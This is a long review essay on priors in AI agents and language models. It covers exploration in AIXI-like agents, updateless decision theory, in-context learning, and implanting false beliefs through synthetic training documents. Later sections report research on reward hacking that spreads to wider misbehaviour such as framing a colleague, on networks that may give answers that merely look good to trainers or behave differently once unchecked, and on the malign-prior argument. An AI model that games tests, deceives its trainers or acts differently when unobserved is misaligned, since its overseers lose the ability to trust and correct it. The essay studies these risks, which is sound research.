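Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. The agent has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior and never gathers the data that would correct that prior. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be optimal. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and the average gap between its expected rewards and the best achievable ones shrinks to zero whichever universal machine it uses.

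This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If it falls into an inescapable trap, it counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

Another remedy is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like the gambler's. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) applies it to agents like AIXI. The agent picks one environment at random, using its posterior probabilities, and acts as if that environment were certainly real. It does so long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, then picks again. An agent with the dogmatic prior picks something other than the punishing environment about once in a thousand draws, so after a thousand draws there is a 63% chance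 that it has done so at least once. If it then deviates and receives a reward, it can discard the punishing environment for good.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's future rewards and the best possible ones goes to zero in every environment to which its prior gives positive weight. They give no rate of convergence and think none is likely to exist for such a large class of environments. Their bound on the total reward the agent loses along the way also requires that the agent can recover from its mistakes. It can't do so if the punishing environment is real, because one unlucky draw then loses it all its future reward.

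Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), presents Thompson sampling as a Bayesian method with an objective guarantee. The method keeps the same prior but changes how the agent acts on it. The agent in the table gives up an expected reward of 0.2 for one of 0.0009, both calculated from its own probabilities.

### A supervised learning phase

One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it was a mistake to look for the one correct prior because none exists. The participant said AI developers should instead begin with a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try many actions. If the agent believed it was in an environment that punishes deviation, a forced deviation would soon refute that belief. The participant expected all universal priors to lead to the same behaviour after a long enough phase, though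 a ridiculous prior would require an extremely long one.

The commenter who had described the "I am stupid" agent asked how anyone would know that the agent had explored enough. Its prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results, and no operator could let the agent test that. Forced exploration would leave some of a bad prior's dangerous beliefs uncorrected, while an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. The forced phase would be useful for priors in between, which reliably become good after a certain amount of exploration, but the commenter didn't know of anyone who had proposed such a prior.

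The first participant replied that an AI would need a learning phase even if somebody wrote down the right prior. No real machine can work out all the consequences of a formula at once, so the AI would start from an approximation of that prior.

Armstrong hoped to find the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs, which he thought might be easier than finding a good prior. The critic answered that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. For example, two theories of physics might fit all the data, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which can't be determined from a general rate of exploration.

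The critic seems right that a learning phase can't replace a good prior. The learning phase corrects false beliefs about actions that an operator is willing to try, and the prior matters most for actions the operator won't try. But the point about blurred priors also holds, so a developer may need both.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are part of the world they model and that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent can treat an action as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what happens next. This could make dogmatic beliefs worse, because the agent may take a deviation from its policy alone as strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

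Researchers have proved that for any true environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is the best response and nothing the agents observe contradicts those beliefs. They conclude that agents need to explore more actively, but warn that random exploration can leave an agent permanently unable to act. They regard safe exploration as an open problem.

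In one of their examples, two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about its next payoff. Each gives a prior weight of α to the hypothesis that the other player's move always copies its own. The rest of its prior covers opponents who move independently. Suppose this part gives a 20% probability to an opponent who always answers defection with defection. If both agents keep defecting, the copying hypothesis gains weight because it predicted matching moves with certainty. Its odds can grow at most fivefold, however, because the other part of the prior never gives the observed moves a probability below 20%. The agents settle into permanent cooperation if α is above 1/6 (at 20%, for example) and permanent defection if it is below (at 15%, for example). The cooperating agents falsely believe that their moves cause the other player's, and no move they see will ever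 contradict this.

Modelling actions and observations together can harm prediction. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI that applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of its actions and rewards. They place it in an environment where each reward equals the action just taken, and prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this pattern. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add to one solves the problem for deterministic environments. The harmful sequences may not matter much in practice, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose them itself.

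### Doubling the odds or doubling the stakes

If a bad prior makes an agent behave badly, changing the prior can fix it. Armstrong showed in *Utility vs Probability* (2015) that changing what the agent values can have exactly the same effect.

Let X be an event that the agent can't affect, and let A and B be two possible actions. The expected advantage of A over B is

P(X) × [u(A | X) − u(B | X)] + P(not X) × [u(A | not X) − u(B | not X)]

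where u is the agent's utility. Doubling the odds on X changes this to

{2P(X) × [u(A | X) − u(B | X)] + P(not X) × [u(A | not X) − u(B | not X)]} / Ω

where Ω = 2P(X) + P(not X) makes the new probabilities add to one. Now leave the probabilities alone and double every utility in the worlds where X happens. The advantage of A is the expression in curly brackets, without the division by Ω. Since Ω is positive and the same for all actions, the agent makes the same choice either way.

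For example, a program decides each night whether to cover a crop. The crop is worth £100 if there is no frost and £65 if frost damages it. A cover costs £10 and prevents all damage, so using one gains £25 on a frosty night and loses £10 on any other. The program gives frost a probability of 1/5.

| Change to the program | Probability of frost | Gain from covering if frost | Gain if no frost | Expected gain |
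|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/5 | 25 | −10 | −3 |
| Double the odds on frost | 1/3 | 25 | −10 | 1.67 |
| Double the stakes in frost | 1/5 | 50 | −10 | 2 |

Either change makes the program cover the crop. The last two expected gains differ only by the factor Ω, which is 1.2 here.

If the program could influence the frost, say by opening the greenhouse vents, the zero point of its utility scale would matter. Doubling the value of a damaged crop from 65 to 130 would make frost better than no frost, so the program would open the vents. But if it measured utility as the shortfall from £100, doubling would turn a loss of 35 into a loss of 70, and it would try harder to prevent frost. Armstrong suggests adding a constant that makes the agent indifferent to whether X happens. Choosing this constant requires the agent's own probabilities, and the indifference can disappear when the agent learns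 something new. For example, an agent that doesn't care how a coin lands may start to care when it learns that somebody it dislikes has bet on heads.

Armstrong preferred to change the utilities because he thought it dangerous to give an AI false beliefs, which might not be stable. A commenter asked for one case in which the two changes lead to different outcomes, arguing that if there was none, one could hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong admitted that his preference came mainly from having seen proposals for false beliefs fail. He then suggested that changing one probability means adjusting many related ones to keep them consistent, while changing utilities avoids this. The commenter answered that doubling the probability of every world in which X is true, and then rescaling, keeps the probabilities consistent automatically. By then Armstrong was no longer sure that changing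 a prior differed from changing a utility.

So someone who sees only an agent's choices can't tell whether an engineer has changed its prior or its values. Asking for forecasts doesn't always help. If the program is rewarded for accuracy by log loss, and the reward counts double on frosty nights, it does best by reporting a 1/3 probability of frost when it believes the probability is 1/5.

The distinction between beliefs and values still matters where frequencies exist. If frost comes on a fifth of nights, a program that puts the chance at 1/3 is wrong about the weather, while one that cares twice as much about frosty nights is not. Hypotheses about the whole world can't be checked against frequencies, which is part of the appeal of Dai's suggestion that a prior measures how much someone cares about each world. One reader of Armstrong's post worried that people might correct the supposed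 errors of others who simply had different values. Armstrong thought beliefs and values were not interchangeable enough for this to be easy, since it would be hard to describe an agent that tries to minimise something as one that has odd beliefs and tries to maximise it.

### Updateless agents

During the argument about the learning phase, its advocate mentioned that the prior and the utility function are hard to separate in updateless decision theory, which Dai invented. An updateless agent chooses a whole policy by maximising

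sum over worlds x of Prior(x) × U(x)

where U(x) is the utility that the policy would bring about in world x. Doubling a world's prior weight and halving its utilities changes no decision. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the best policy is the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by the agent's prior beliefs. More familiar theories pick the best action at each moment using the posterior.

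An updateless agent still responds to evidence. The gambler's best policy includes "if the right lever pays, stay with it", which affects only the worlds where that lever pays. In ordinary cases like this, she acts just as she would if she conditioned on the evidence. Her weights on the worlds never change, so Yudkowsky's remark that priors don't update is literally true of her.

The two approaches recommend different choices in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor of people's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for £100. If it lands heads, he gives you £10,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that conditions on this refuses, because paying now would only lose it £100, although before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays, because it judges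 policies by the prior, under which the expected value of paying is half of £10,000 minus half of £100, or £4,950.

The reason to keep one prior permanently is that an agent that expects to act against its own earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself so that it won't, and self-modification is risky for an AI. An updateless agent, which keeps judging policies by its original prior, has no such conflict. It would also have as much reason to resist a change to its prior as a change to its goals, since either would lead to policies that it now considers worse.

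The agent can seem to stick to its prior too closely. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a case in which the predictor returns a week later with the same request, based on the same toss. The prior still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the agent pays again. If the predictor came every week for a year, the agent would pay a total of £5,200, even though it knew the coin had landed tails.

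The prior may also leave out something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that early AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, while still unaware of many relevant possibilities. When a closed-minded updateless agent thinks of a new possibility, it keeps to its plan, whereas an open-minded one writes a new prior that includes the possibility and then follows the policy it should have adopted at the outset, judged by that new prior. Unlike conditioning, this requires the agent to decide afresh how much weight to give the new possibility. It may also let a rival manipulate the agent by choosing which new possibilities to bring to its attention.

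## Priors inside trained neural networks

A developer who builds an updateless agent or a prior-fitted network has to write down a prior, or a program that generates data from one. The developers of a general-purpose language model instead choose an architecture, fill it with random numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until the network predicts text well. Before seeing any tosses of a coin, the trained model still assigns a probability to heads, so something in this process acts as a prior.

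Different things serve as the prior at different stages. Before training, the architecture and the spread of the random weights make some functions from input to output more likely than others. Pretraining on a vast collection of text then produces a base model, which is the starting point for later training, such as the training that turns it into a chat assistant. Finally, a prompt changes the finished model's predictions but not its weights.

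Training changes a network's weights in small steps to reduce log loss and never applies Bayes' rule explicitly. Researchers have to find out by experiment how closely it resembles conditioning. If each stage of training worked by exact conditioning, the posterior of one stage would be the prior of the next, as it is from one coin toss to the next. Two hypotheses that gave all the training text the same probability would then finish training with the odds they had at the start, so the untrained network would still affect the final odds.

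### Simple functions in random networks

To measure the first stage, researchers fill a network with random weights many times and record which function it computes each time. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) does this for functions that turn seven binary digits into one. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all of them were equally probable, the study's 100 million random networks would almost certainly have computed 100 million different functions. Instead, the probability of a function f fell roughly as

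P(f) ∼ 2^(−K(f))

where K(f) is the function's complexity, estimated from how well its list of outputs compresses. A function that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less probable. There are also about a million times as many functions at that level, so the two effects roughly cancel, and complex functions don't swamp simple ones. The pattern resembles Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses by program length, although nobody designed the networks to have it.

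The bias towards simple functions also depends on the spread of the random weights. It was weaker when the weights' standard deviation was 8, the largest value in the study. A developer can therefore alter this prior by changing the standard deviation before training starts.

*Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) attributes the usefulness of this bias to the structure in real data, much as Goldblum and colleagues did. But functions of seven digits are very different from language, and drawing weights at random leaves out the optimiser, which may favour some of the functions that fit the data over others.

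### Coin tosses in a prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and many researchers have suggested that it approximates Bayesian updating. Coin flips are a good test of this because the right answer is easy to calculate.

Gupta and colleagues tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters on 50 versions of an unfinished sentence about a coin toss, and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads. Some of the models represent "heads" as one token but split "tails" into two, which suggests that "tails" was rarer in their training text. If so, their prior reflects how often people write each word rather than how often coins land each way.

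Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change this. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias was stated, although models trained to follow instructions did somewhat better. Examples worked better. For Llama-3.1-8B, as few as three example tosses improved the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not fully correct them. A Bayesian, by contrast, would learn far more from a reliable statement of the coin's bias than from three tosses.

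The researchers then switched coins partway through, with 50 tosses at a 75% chance of heads followed by 50 at 25%. Ordinary conditioning did not match the models' forecasts. A better match came from shrinking the old counts of heads and tails before adding each new toss:

new count = γ × old count + 1 if the toss landed that way, or + 0 if it didn't

This is ordinary conditioning when γ = 1. If γ is smaller, older tosses get less weight, and the total count cannot stay above 1/(1 − γ) for long.

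| Model | Best-fitting γ | Effective number of tosses remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

Fading makes sense when a coin may change, and this one did. But a forecaster who remembers only 1.9 tosses moves more than halfway to certainty after every toss, while someone using Laplace's rule who has already seen 1,000 tosses moves only about a thousandth of the way on the next one. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. That is hard to accept for the models at the bottom of the table, unless their prior is that coins change almost constantly.

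Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a different error. They gave seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of a coin with a fixed probability of heads and compared the models' forecasts with Laplace's rule. Small models often stayed too close to 1/2, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. No symmetric Beta prior could cause the larger models' error. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, for example, every such prior gives a forecast between 0.50 and 0.75. A prior that puts nearly all its probability on heavily biased coins could cause it. But no prior explains why the smaller models' forecasts also depended on whether the same tosses arrived one at a time in a conversation or all together in one prompt.

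In another of their tasks, the models had to identify which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of ratings, then predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. For a Bayesian, a better posterior over the types should lead to a better forecast. Part of the models' shortfall against the Bayesian benchmark was unavoidable, because they had only each type's average ratings, while the benchmark used the full distributions.

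### A test that works for any prior

It is always possible to blame a strange forecast on a strange prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, got around this with a test that every Bayesian passes if she thinks the order of the observations is irrelevant. It uses the requirement that caused trouble for maximum entropy: her current forecast must equal the weighted average of the forecasts she might have next. With the uniform prior after 9 heads in 10 tosses, those are 11/13 after another head and 10/13 after a tail, and

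10/12 × 11/13 + 2/12 × 10/13 = 10/12

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. If a model's forecasts tend to drift when it receives data drawn from its own predictions, no prior of this kind can account for those forecasts.

Falck and colleagues found violations of the martingale property in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would, and they concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. This is a more serious objection than giving old tosses less weight, because a forecaster who does this still passes the martingale test and fails only the requirement that order shouldn't matter.

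A year later, Gupta and colleagues claimed only that language models' predictions behave much as a Bayesian's would, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. Forecasts can look Bayesian on a graph and still fail an exact test of Bayes' rule. This matters when trying to recover a model's prior from its answers, because answers that don't follow from any prior can't reveal one.

### Recovering a model's prior

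*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) tries to measure GPT-4's priors with a method psychologists developed for people. In a coin example, the model would see ten tosses and estimate the chance of heads. A program would then use that estimate to generate ten new tosses, show the model only those, and ask for another estimate. After many rounds, the estimates should follow the model's prior, whatever tosses the program began with. The study ran 100 of these sequences in each experiment, on topics that included proportions, the strength of causes and everyday quantities.

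The method assumes that in-context learning is Bayesian, which Falck and colleagues dispute, and that each answer is a random draw from the posterior. Suppose instead that a model has a uniform prior but always reports the most probable value, which is the proportion of heads it has just seen. Eventually, all ten tosses will land the same way. The model will answer 0 or 1, the next ten tosses will match, and every later answer will be the same. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model's prior includes only two-headed and two-tailed coins. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) compares random and deterministic answers in this kind of experiment and proposes a way to tell which kind a model gives.

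Asking a model to state its prior is simpler, but the model may not use the prior it states. To check, *AutoElicit* (2024) collects a model's predictions for many inputs, fits a linear formula to them, and treats the distribution of the fitted parameters as the prior the model is using. It then repeats this with examples in the prompt to get a posterior, which should follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. The check is unreliable if the model doesn't predict using a roughly linear formula.

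### Changing the text a model learns from

The most thorough way to change a language model's starting beliefs is to change its pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI systems. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them. Reading about AI systems in general had given the models something like a prior over how to act as one.

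Repeating pretraining is expensive, so developers often add such documents afterwards, in a stage called midtraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading runs. They trained one version of the model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 worked examples. At first, every example was ambiguous, because the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The researchers then replaced 164 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the motive opposite to the one in the documents.

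| Documents | Worked examples | Later choices that followed the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

This is a weakness of midtraining for a developer, as Baines and colleagues say, but it is also roughly how a prior should behave. Ambiguous examples are equally probable under both motives, so the documents determine the outcome. The other 164 examples distinguish the motives. Suppose that, when the motives conflict, a charter-follower picks the profitable crew 10% of the time and a profit-maximiser picks it 90% of the time. Each conflicting example then multiplies the odds of the profit motive by 9, and 164 of them multiply the odds by about 10¹⁵⁶. That would outweigh almost any prior, so a perfect Bayesian would have switched even more completely than these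 models did.

Their other results fit this picture less well. The charter has seven clauses, and in one experiment the worked examples demonstrated only five, which the models learned almost perfectly. For the other two, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Someone who thought the dispatchers probably followed the whole charter would have become more confident about all seven clauses after seeing five obeyed. The gain in compliance was smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

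The effect of midtraining also depended on the training that followed. In another model, midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. Baines and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. An Anthropic team found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning, while an OpenAI team found that they tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

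### Implanting a fact

Developers can also train a finished model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with 24 claims, usually one at a time, using 40,000 documents for each. They defined a model's belief in a claim as the extent to which it used the claim in other tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally like a true one.

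One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model trained on this claim used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven and factored it into estimates of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the implanted beliefs also persisted through four rounds of argument with another model, and through a warning that the training had taught the model something false. A model that was only given the claim in a prompt behaved similarly at first, but often abandoned the claim when challenged.

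The more probable a model found a claim beforehand, the better the claim took hold. On most measures, that initial probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. Implausible claims also needed more training documents to take hold. A model trained on documents saying gravity follows an inverse-cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a passage. In these results, the training documents seem to act as evidence that competes with the model's prior.

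When every document began with a warning that it was synthetic text meant to instil a false belief, the model still believed the more plausible claims almost as strongly as without the warning. It could easily identify the documents as false when asked. A Bayesian who trusted the warning would have learned nothing about cakes from the rest of the document, so the effect of training seems to have depended mainly on what the documents asserted and little on whether they were reliable.

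In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe claims without a separate training run for each one. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by a tag stating its claim. They then put new claims in the tag and counted the answers that relied on the claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. After this training, a claim in the prompt worked more like background knowledge than like the evidence it would normally be.

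When a user objected twice, the model held on to a claim less often than models trained on that claim alone. It also did badly with claims about events after its original training data ended, even though it had no earlier beliefs about them to overcome, because it tended to attribute the claims to the prompt. Further training to stop it from mentioning the prompt raised its scores. But this training directly rewarded what the test measures, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the claims any more deeply.

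### Adding an association and breaking one

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied how implanted beliefs affect what a model learns next. They used a known problem with reward hacking, which means passing tests by exploiting their flaws instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in coding exercises often start behaving badly elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague. Adding a prompt during training that says the hacking is acceptable largely prevents the bad behavior elsewhere.

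They tested whether training on documents beforehand could have the same effect. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Its outputs then described reward hacking favourably, even in debates. But once it had learned to hack, it behaved worse than hacking models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

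Documents worked when they taught a new link. Another set of documents associated reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Learning to hack did not normally affect a model's answers to ethical questions, but models trained on these documents gave much more consequentialist answers after learning to hack.

Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can add an association but does not easily override one from pretraining, which uses perhaps thousands of times as much text. They tested only one model and one set of exercises. They also suspect that their documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour by discussing reward hacking so much. In their tests, a sentence in the prompt succeeded where 200 million tokens of documents failed, whereas in Slocum and colleagues' tests, documents produced more durable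 beliefs than prompts did.

### Steering as a shift in the odds

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without training it or changing its prompt. In activation steering, they record the network's internal activity on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that show some trait and prompts that don't. They then take the average difference in activity between the two sets and add a multiple of it, m, to the network's activity while it runs.

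Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat this as a change of prior and treat examples in the prompt as evidence. After N examples of a trait, the model's odds on displaying it are

log odds = b + a × m + c × N^(1−α)

Here b stands for the original prior odds, a × m for the steering, and the last term for the evidence. The constants a, b, c and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour.

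Suppose b is −6, c is 1 and α is 1/2. The trait starts with odds of about 1 to 400, and the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

The team tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about personas, such as a psychopath or someone who thinks life has no meaning. The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. With enough examples, the model displayed the trait almost every time at all the strengths tested, so evidence eventually outweighed the steering, as it would an ordinary prior.

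If the model were conditioning on independent examples, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but in the formula each further example counts for less. The formula also describes only averages over many questions, and it fails when the steering is too strong. Steering had no clear effect on some other models. It can also change beliefs other than the intended one. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief about anger. The paper treats this as an unintended side effect, though it might be a reasonable inference about a story.

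### A new prior or more evidence

Bigelow and colleagues call steering a change of prior because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. But a fixed paragraph of evidence at the top of every prompt would have the same effect in their formula, since the terms are added. A perfect Bayesian would make the same predictions whether the shift came from its prior or from evidence.

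Yudkowsky's view can account for most of these interventions. The architecture, the random initial weights and the optimiser together determine what a network will predict after any possible training text, so they amount to one large table, and new documents only select a different row. On this view, a developer changes the deepest prior only by changing the network's design or training procedure. Steering is harder to explain this way, because it alters the network's activity directly without giving it anything to observe.

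For a developer, it matters more whether an intervention changes how the model will respond to later data. Two models can give the same answers now and learn differently later, like the coin forecasters who agreed about the first toss and then diverged. In two cases, the documents changed what a model said more reliably than what it went on to learn. Jose and Stastny's model gave the intended answers about reward hacking and then generalised in the wrong direction. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, the model that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that hadn't.

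Training on the worked examples first and the documents afterwards could help to separate the two explanations, because conditioning gives the same posterior whichever data come first. Baines and colleagues always trained on the documents first, so the 164 conflicting examples may have prevailed because they were stronger evidence or merely because they came last.

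## A wrong prior as a safety problem

A neural network's design and training procedure favour some conclusions over others, whatever data developers train it on. In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this built-in prior is a safety problem. He notes that training may settle on the function with the smallest weights, or the one the optimiser finds most easily, and that neither is close to what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they may generalise in ways people wouldn't endorse when new cases differ from the training data.

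More data can correct a bad prior only if the data bear on the question. A developer can check tomorrow's rain forecast, but may not be able to tell whether a network's assessment of a complicated plan is true or merely convincing. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a review of Christiano's ideas, describes two policies that a network might learn. The network could answer accurately or give whatever answer would look best to the people training it. If people can reliably check the answers during training, both policies give the same answers, so the data don't change the odds between them.

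Christiano thinks the second policy may be simpler, because it requires only information people can access. Suppose it is 10 bits simpler, and the network's prior halves a policy's probability for each extra bit. The second policy is then about a thousand times more probable than the first, and adding more checkable questions doesn't change that ratio.

Christiano had a similar worry about goals. A network might contain a goal-directed process that predicts well only because good predictions currently serve its goal. During training it would look just like an honest predictor, but it might behave differently once nobody could check or modify it. He thought it was unclear how serious these problems would be in practice.

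### Reasoners inside the universal prior

The universal prior weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its programs. Christiano argues that if people used it for important decisions, intelligent beings inside its hypotheses could gain control of its predictions. Writers on the subject call such a prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument.

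Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Simple rules can produce complex results, as in Conway's Game of Life, where a few fixed rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. Evolution would probably produce intelligent beings with goals in some of these universes. Those beings might work out that people elsewhere were using the universal prior, and might want to influence those people's decisions.

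To do this, they could write data in a part of their universe that a short program would read as its output. They could simulate our world, copy everything our predictor had seen so far, and add a false continuation at the moment that mattered most to them. As with "ten zeros, then ones", past data can't be evidence against their program, but here they have chosen when the switch will happen.

The argument also requires these programs to have enough prior weight. An honest program has to specify our laws of physics and then where in our universe to find the predictor's camera, which could take many bits. The aliens can choose a place that is easy to specify in their own universe. They have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, but they can concentrate on data that somebody is using to make important decisions. These invented numbers show how the comparison works:

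| What the program has to specify | Honest program | Program containing aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 200 bits | 150 bits |
| Where to read the data | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Cost of the aliens' dividing their output among targets | – | 100 bits |
| Total | 500 bits | 300 bits |

With these numbers, the aliens' program has 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of the honest one. If dividing their output took 350 bits instead of 100, the honest program would have 2⁵⁰ times the weight of theirs. Nobody knows the real numbers, and critics have argued that malign programs make up only a small part of the prior. An honest program might also use fewer bits by looking for important data, but it would have to define "important" very briefly, while the aliens can work out what is important by thinking about it.

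The log(1/w) bound gives little protection. It allows the predictor to lose up to 500 bits more than the honest program in the table, and giving the truth a probability of one in a thousand on a crucial prediction adds only about 10 bits to its loss.

### Is this an attack or good reasoning?

The AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he explains that he thought the universal prior's conclusions were sound, so if it implied that it was probably in a simulation whose owners would interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too. He has since been partly persuaded, because the universal prior treats its data as the output of a program but does not include the fact that it is itself running on a computer. The aliens can take this fact into account, which gives them information that the prior lacks.

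Christiano thinks the aliens gain their advantage because picking a random program is a poor way to choose a hypothesis. Suppose a programming language requires every character to be typed ten times. A useful program of 100 characters would then take 1,000, while a 200-character interpreter for a better language, followed by the 100-character program, would take only 300. The prior would favour the shorter version, which in effect replaces it with a better prior. An intelligent agent that had worked out a better prior could play the same role as the interpreter, but it might have aims of its own. Christiano would prefer to give the system such a good prior at the start that no agent inside it could do better.

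In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi says that the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. If he is right, replacing that prior may not solve the problem, because any predictor that gives enough weight to being in a simulation could be open to the same influence.

Others doubt that the argument makes sense even for the universal prior. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that beings inside a program can't use an uncomputable prior or exactly simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where people use it. They could look for people using an approximation, but that approximation would itself contain programs whose inhabitants have to approximate it even more crudely, and it is unclear whether any accuracy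 would remain after several such layers.

Real predictors also have limited computing time. A penalty on slow programs should favor the honest hypothesis, because a program containing aliens has to simulate the aliens as well as produce our data. This advantage could disappear if the aliens discovered a way to predict our world that was much faster than any method a short program could specify directly. A network that does a fixed amount of computation for each answer can't simulate a universe, so the alien argument doesn't apply to it directly.

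The worry about goal-directed processes inside a network depends on whether training favours such processes over more direct ways to predict, not on aliens. Small random networks have a measured bias towards simple functions, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how simply a large network could represent a goal-directed predictor.

### Searching for beliefs that people find plausible

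Christiano's proposal for getting the right prior is also known as imitative generalisation. It starts with a dataset D of questions x and known answers y, along with new questions of a different kind. If D were small, a person could study it, learn the relevant lessons and answer the new questions. Since D may contain billions of examples, the method instead looks for a text Z that contains those lessons. People judge how plausible Z is, and they predict individual answers on the assumption that Z is true. The best Z is the one that maximises

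log Prior(Z) + sum over (x, y) in D of log P(y | x, Z)

These are an ordinary log prior and log likelihood, except that people estimate both probabilities. Networks learn to imitate these judgements so that nobody has to go through the whole dataset for every candidate text.

Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, illustrates the idea with dog breeds. Suppose D contains 100 labelled photographs, and most of the huskies in it are standing in snow. The new photographs were taken in summer. The probabilities in the table below are invented, and the logarithms are to base 2.

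| Background text Z | Prior(Z) | Average probability given to the right breed | log Prior | Log likelihood of 100 photos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | 1/4 | 0.90 | −2.0 | −15.2 | −17.2 |
| A dog in snow is a husky | 1/10,000 | 0.95 | −13.3 | −7.4 | −20.7 |
| Huskies look like wolves, and most of these ones are in snow | 1/40 | 0.97 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −9.7 |

(The averages are geometric, so that 100 photographs give the totals shown.)

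A network trained directly on the photographs might learn to rely on snow, because the data are about 220 times as probable under that rule as under the first text. People find the rule implausible, so its total is lower. The third text, which records the snow as a fact about this collection, has the highest total. A person who reads it will still look for wolf-like features in the summer photographs.

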